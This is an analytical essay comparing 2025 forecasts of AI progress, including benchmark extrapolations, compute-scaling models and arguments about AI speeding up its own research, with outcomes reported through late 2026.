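Forecasters who extended benchmark trends in 2025 were about right on coding and too cautious on mathematics. Their forecasts of how models with higher scores would affect science are harder to check, because the effect depends on how researchers use the models and on whether AI speeds up its own development.

### The method behind *AI in 2030*

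In *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 forecast commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI projects that training compute will reach about 10^29 FLOP by 2030. It assumes that capability will keep rising with compute and extends the trend on benchmarks where models are already improving. It then considers what solving those benchmarks would mean for scientists, based on how people already use AI and on the opinions of experts in each field.

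Most of the argument depends on the assumption that capability rises with compute. Epoch AI accepts that developers will need new methods, but thinks researchers will probably find them faster than companies can build data centres, so compute would still limit how fast capability improves. It compares the growth in compute expected by 2030 to the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. This comparison overstates the expected growth, since a thousandfold increase over the leading models of 2025 is less than a tenth of the 11,000-fold increase between those two.

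For the benchmark forecasts, Epoch AI picks tests that resemble work in a field and keeps only scores that were probably records when they came out. It adjusts the scores for guessing, then fits an S-shaped curve of score against date. Training compute is not part of this calculation and only provides a reason to expect the curve to hold, so a correct forecast is weak evidence that compute caused the improvement. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, well below the largest runs of 2025, and scores still rose about as fast as forecast or faster.

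Epoch AI presents the results as a minimum that covers tasks on which models had already begun to improve. It gives no date for AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled person, because benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI.

### A forecast worked through

The SWE-bench Verified scores given earlier show how such a forecast works. Five of the models listed up to August 2025 set a new high, from GPT-4o's 33% in August 2024 to GPT-5's 74.9% a year later. An S-curve turns into a straight line, which is easier to extend, after converting each score to log-odds:

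log-odds = ln(score ÷ (ceiling − score))

With a ceiling of 100%, GPT-4o's score becomes ln(33 ÷ 67), or −0.71, and GPT-5's becomes 1.09. The best-fitting line through the five points is:

log-odds = −0.49 + 0.147 × months since August 2024

On this line, the odds of solving a task grow 5.8-fold a year. The line reaches a score of 95% (log-odds of 2.94) after 23.4 months, in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% that month, and Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%.

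Such a close match is partly due to luck. In April 2026 the line implied a score of 92%, but GPT-5.5 scored 85%. Leaving out GPT-4o, the first of the five models, would move the date when the line reaches 95% from July to November 2026.

The date also depends on the assumed ceiling, which is below 100% if some of the tests reject correct answers. Each row of the table comes from a new line fitted to the same five scores.

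| Assumed ceiling | Growth in odds per year | Reaches 85% | Reaches 90% | Reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.8× | November 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| 95% | 6.8× | December 2025 | May 2026 | never |
| 90% | 8.4× | February 2026 | never | never |

If forecasters assume a lower ceiling, the existing scores are closer to the maximum and the odds appear to grow faster, but the forecast reaches high scores later or never. Forecasters can't tell from the five scores which ceiling is right, so they need other evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* considers whether faulty questions had limited scores on one benchmark to about 80%. It concludes that this is unlikely, because only 5 to 10% of the questions were probably faulty and models had together solved 87% of the problems at least once.

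Even good evidence about errors in a benchmark can mislead. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests a maximum score of about 84%, but every score in the earlier table from GPT-5.5 onwards is higher.

### The forecasts in late 2026

| Forecast in September 2025 | Expected date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models solve SWE-bench | 2026 | 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified in July 2026 |
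| Models solve RE-Bench | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Models solve FrontierMath | As early as 2027 | 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 in September 2026 |
| AI proves substantive theorems on its own | Plausible before 2030 | First major result in May 2026 |
| Desk-based research becomes at least 10 to 20% more productive | By 2030 | No direct measurement |

The SWE-bench forecast was correct about the score, though a model that solves the benchmark still can't be trusted to fix every bug in a real project. The RE-Bench forecast is harder to judge. The benchmark has no perfect score, so Epoch AI set the ceiling at 1.5, which is 50% higher than the score of the strong solution METR's experts prepared. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours suggests that models now succeed more than half the time on tasks as long as RE-Bench's, but that is a lower standard than scoring 50% higher than the experts'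 solution.

Models improved on the FrontierMath benchmark sooner than expected. According to Bengio and colleagues, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute were more cautious than Epoch AI. The experts saw an even chance that models would solve 55% of the benchmark's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on the research-level problems.

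The largest forecasting error was on proving new theorems, where Epoch AI had seen little improvement from scaling and had no benchmark trend to extend. Eight months later, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, four months before a model solved nearly all of FrontierMath's Tier 4. The mathematicians Epoch AI quoted had imagined that an AI able to solve FrontierMath would check calculations, test conjectures and do routine technical work while people supplied the insight. By the time such a model existed, AI had already settled research problems that had defeated specialists. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Google has since begun producing proofs too.

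Informal judgement did better than the curves here. In a 2025 podcast about the same trends, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI said that by 2030 an AI would likely have done most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics, with mathematicians guiding it. They also said a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within five years would not greatly surprise them. Alpöge's account of his work with Claude closely matches the division of work they described, and the proof came only about a year after the podcast.

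Epoch AI based its forecast of a 10 to 20% productivity gain on studies of programmers with coding assistants, not on a benchmark curve. It assumed that other researchers would gain at least as much in their desk work by 2030. Even for programmers, the evidence was mixed. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which summarises the forecast, counts seven studies, six of which found gains of 20 to 70%. The seventh, arguably the most rigorous, was METR's first trial, in which AI slowed programmers down.

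The results of METR's repeat of that trial are consistent with the forecast, but also with no gain. There is no comparable trial with mathematicians or theoretical biologists. A gain of 10 to 20% in desk work now looks modest given how much models have improved since the early coding assistants, but nobody has shown that scientists have achieved it.

Epoch AI also rated how easily each field could use AI, based on reliability, fit with existing work, cost and the supply of specialist data. Software engineering rated well on all four. Predicting how molecules behave rated badly on reliability, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot, and on data, because new data require experiments. The one uncertainty for mathematics was whether mathematicians would have to start writing proofs in formal languages. This proved less of an obstacle than it seemed, because models learned to formalize proofs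 themselves.

### If compute grows more slowly

Epoch AI's benchmark curves would look the same whether or not compute kept growing. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues published a model whose forecast depends directly on compute. They measure growth on a logarithmic scale, so halving growth means slowing from fourfold a year to twofold.

They begin by assuming that a model's time horizon depends only on effective compute. If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then:

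growth in horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

They next assume that better methods come from experiments, and that ideas get harder to find as methods improve:

growth in algorithmic efficiency ∝ (experimental compute)^λ ÷ (algorithmic efficiency)^β

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, growth in efficiency settles at the level where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. That level is λ/β times the growth in experimental compute. If experimental and training compute also grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into one:

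growth in horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth in compute will halve the growth in time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.45 by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in one family share training methods. A separate estimate of λ/β is about 0.95, so horizons should grow 0.89 times as fast as compute. If compute grew fourfold a year, the horizon would double every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR originally measured. The doubling time would be 13.6 months if compute grew twofold a year.

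The forecast uses OpenAI's internal projections of its spending, as reported in the press. These imply that growth in the company's compute will slow from about 2028. A 50% time horizon of one month would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. A one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be delayed by seven years. This delay is longer because models are further from the 80% milestone, so more of the remaining progress happens after compute growth has slowed.

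The delays could be even longer, because gains from compute within the two families levelled off slightly at the highest levels of compute. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for a 50% horizon of one week rose from two years to seven. However, two families provide little evidence for a forecast that runs into the 2030s.

Time horizons have since grown faster than the trend that the model starts from. GPT-5's horizon was about three hours in August 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to 5.4 hours by February 2026, but METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take another 3.8 doublings. That would happen in spring 2028 at the old pace, or summer 2027 at the recent pace of 4.7 months per doubling. Models might therefore reach the one-month milestone before OpenAI's projected slowdown has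 much effect. The slowdown could still delay the milestone at 80% reliability, because Opus 4.6's horizon at that level was only about an hour, more than seven doublings short of a month.

In 2025, Sevilla and Edelman also expected compute growth to slow. They thought annual growth in the largest training runs would fall from fivefold to between 2.5-fold and threefold within about two years, because developers would stop making the runs longer. Epoch AI's estimate in November 2026 was still fivefold, but it is an average since 2020, so one slower year would barely change it.

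The model's most disputable assumption is that experimental compute, not labour, limits the discovery of better methods. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth in compute would then slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI systems that do research would make a large difference, because their number and ability would grow as models improved. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast no longer applies if AI begins to drive its own progress in this way.

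### Counting AI systems as researchers

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) forecast much faster progress because they treat AI systems as additional researchers. They start by multiplying the recent yearly gains together. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods make each operation three times as effective, for a combined gain of 13.5-fold. Anthropic's informal estimate of another threefold gain from post-training brings the total to about 40-fold a year.

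The forecasters suppose that AI systems have come to contribute as much to research as all human researchers combined, and ask how fast the AI contribution would grow from there. They estimate that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls to about a tenth each year, while the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Developers could therefore run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before.

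MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort, based on annual increases of 2,400% and at most 4%. Comparing percentages this way exaggerates the difference. Measured by how often each doubles, AI effort would still grow about 80 times as fast.

The tenfold yearly fall in running costs is a weak point. It fits past prices, since the cost of matching GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens in less than three years. But according to a footnote in the same paper, halving a model's running cost by making it smaller takes four times as much effective training compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, running costs would fall only about threefold a year, and the number of AI researchers would grow 8-fold instead of 25-fold.

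MacAskill and Moorhouse expect limits on power and chips to slow these trends over the coming decade. In their moderate scenario, each year training compute and inference compute both grow 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency doubles. AI research effort would still grow about 12-fold a year, or a hundred-billion-fold in ten years. They argue that this growth would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Progress would speed up most in mathematics and computer science, and least in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development.

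The multiplication works only if more AI researchers can make up for what each one does badly. A million copies of the same model would share its weaknesses, such as the poor judgement Epoch AI found when it tested models on its own work. More copies help most where a program can pick out the best of many attempts, as it can in mathematics.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI with human-level abilities, using comparisons such as the brain's computing capacity, and projected that developers would have that much in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the assumptions held up but that the date now looks about twenty years too late. Such dates depend heavily on the assumed rate of growth. A millionfold gap in compute takes 20 years to close if compute doubles every year, but six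 if it grows tenfold every year.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Tom Davidson revised Cotra's forecast in 2023 to allow for AI that improves AI, moving the central date from 2053 to 2043. MacAskill and Moorhouse include the same possibility in their faster scenario, where algorithmic efficiency grows eightfold a year instead of twofold.

Such a feedback loop might weaken over time. If the first AI researchers doubled the performance of the next generation, but that generation managed only a 1.5-fold improvement and the one after it still less, progress would jump and then slow down. Photocopiers must have helped the engineers who designed later photocopiers, but that didn't make photocopying technology improve faster and faster. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance or efficiency. MacAskill and Moorhouse think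 the chance of this is roughly even, based on past gains in several kinds of software.

The AI 2027 scenario describes a loop of this kind month by month. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, AI Futures Project compared its scenario with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the project had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best models scored below 75%. At 65% of the original pace, the scenario's rapid run-up to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

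*2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions it checked about 2025 had also overestimated progress, though people who make bold predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot of it.

Forecasts for 2026 were more often too low. A forecaster who now works at METR published predictions for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence on 14 January, and within a month thought the ones about software engineering were much too conservative. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* was several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

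METR's main explanation for the doubled rate of progress, that AI is doing AI research, is hard to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues' model, which rules out a large effect from AI labour. But the explanation doesn't establish a self-sustaining loop. A single large improvement in researchers' tools would also double the rate of progress, which would then stay at the new level. Zvi points out that a naive extrapolation would bring full self-improvement in less than a year, but one acceleration can't show that another will follow.

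Expert opinion was divided before these results. In a pilot study described by Bengio and colleagues, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could outperform people on month-long research projects.

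### Objections to reading the future from benchmarks

In their influential 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against such forecasts. They say test scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do professional work, because tests measure what is easy to measure. GPT-4's high mark on the American bar exam, for instance, showed that it knew a lot of law, not that it could do a lawyer's job. They also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners reorganised the buildings and the work around them.

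Naam bases the first argument on records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds a growing gap between the forecasts and real work. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published equally detailed figures. This omission is significant because METR found the acceleration at Anthropic.

Epoch AI replies that benchmarks have always exaggerated what models could do, but that models still became more useful as they solved them. This is a good defence of the trend if the exaggeration stays about the same, because performance on real work would then improve as benchmark scores do, after a delay. OpenAI's internal success rates fit that pattern at 50% reliability but not at 80%, where Naam finds much slower growth. The 80% standard is closer to what most employers would want before handing over a task.

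The argument about adoption also has support. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI systems that match doctors in research studies often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely. In *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Lee (2025) expected models to keep improving rapidly while their effect on the economy stayed modest.

Programmers took up coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Sevilla and Edelman expect later advances to spread faster than earlier technologies did, because developers can add new abilities to products people already have on their phones, such as ChatGPT. Models can also write the software that connects them to a company's existing systems.

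A shortage of chips might slow adoption, though Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely. If a quarter of the working hours of the world's three billion workers could move to computers, that would equal the work of 750 million people. People work a third of the time, so one H100 for each worker needed at any moment would come to about 250 million H100s. Epoch AI projected that there would be 600 million by 2030. If spending on chips stopped growing after 2026, however, there would be only about 280 million by the end of 2029, and developers would want many of those for research and training.

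Adoption matters much more in some sciences than in others. OpenAI could give its own model open problems and publish the proofs without any university changing how it works, but a new drug has to pass through laboratories, hospitals and regulators that no AI company controls. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong for medicine, where Epoch AI agrees with the sceptics, and weak for pure mathematics, where AI produced major results before most mathematicians had changed their methods.

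Another objection is that every exponential trend eventually flattens, which is true but doesn't help predict when. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) collects forecasts that predicted a levelling-off too early, including years of official projections for solar power. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted that growth would soon slow. The next model's time horizon was well above their curve. The essay recommends working out what drives a trend and when that will run out, instead of guessing from the shape of the line. For AI, that means examining chips, power, money and the supply of new methods.

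The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) described four scenarios for AI progress to 2030, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce, and considered all of them plausible. Progress could stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960; slow, as the discovery of antibiotics did once researchers had found the easy ones; continue steadily, as improvements in computer chips did for five decades; or accelerate, as DNA sequencing did. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 would quickly do many tasks that take people hours but would still be unreliable, which is already a fair description of the models of early 2026.

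### Where extrapolation fails

Forecasters can't extend a trend on a test where models still score zero. If a model solves none of the 50 problems on a test, its true success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 6%. If the odds of success then grew 5.8-fold a year, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, a model that starts at 6% would reach 50% in about a year and a half, while one that starts at 0.1% would need almost four years. Either model could have scored zero on the day of the forecast. The growth rate is also a guess, because it comes from a different test.

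Many of the most important scientific tasks are in this position or have no test. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark that fully covered proposing a hypothesis in biology and identifying the experiments to test it. Forecasters have to rely on demonstrations and expert opinion for such tasks, and in mathematics the experts were too cautious.

Trends are also hard to extend when a test is saturated. When scores are near 100%, a handful of questions can change the log-odds as much as months of progress did earlier. On SWE-bench Verified, the difference between 97% and 98% is five tasks, and several of the remaining failures may be due to faults in the tests. Researchers can move to a harder benchmark, but the new trend starts with only a few data points. Combined scales such as the ECI delay saturation by linking old tests to new ones, but they still need some tests that the best models fail.

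Changes of method can also break a trend without warning. On GPQA Diamond, after adjusting for guessing, GPT-4 scored 8% in June 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 40% in October 2024. Extending a line through their log-odds gives 46% for December 2024 and 68% for July 2025. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 68% in December 2024, seven months ahead of that line. The comparison is rough because GPT-4's score was barely above chance. Many researchers had predicted that models would need to make better use of inference compute, but they couldn't tell from the earlier scores when developers would find a way to do it.
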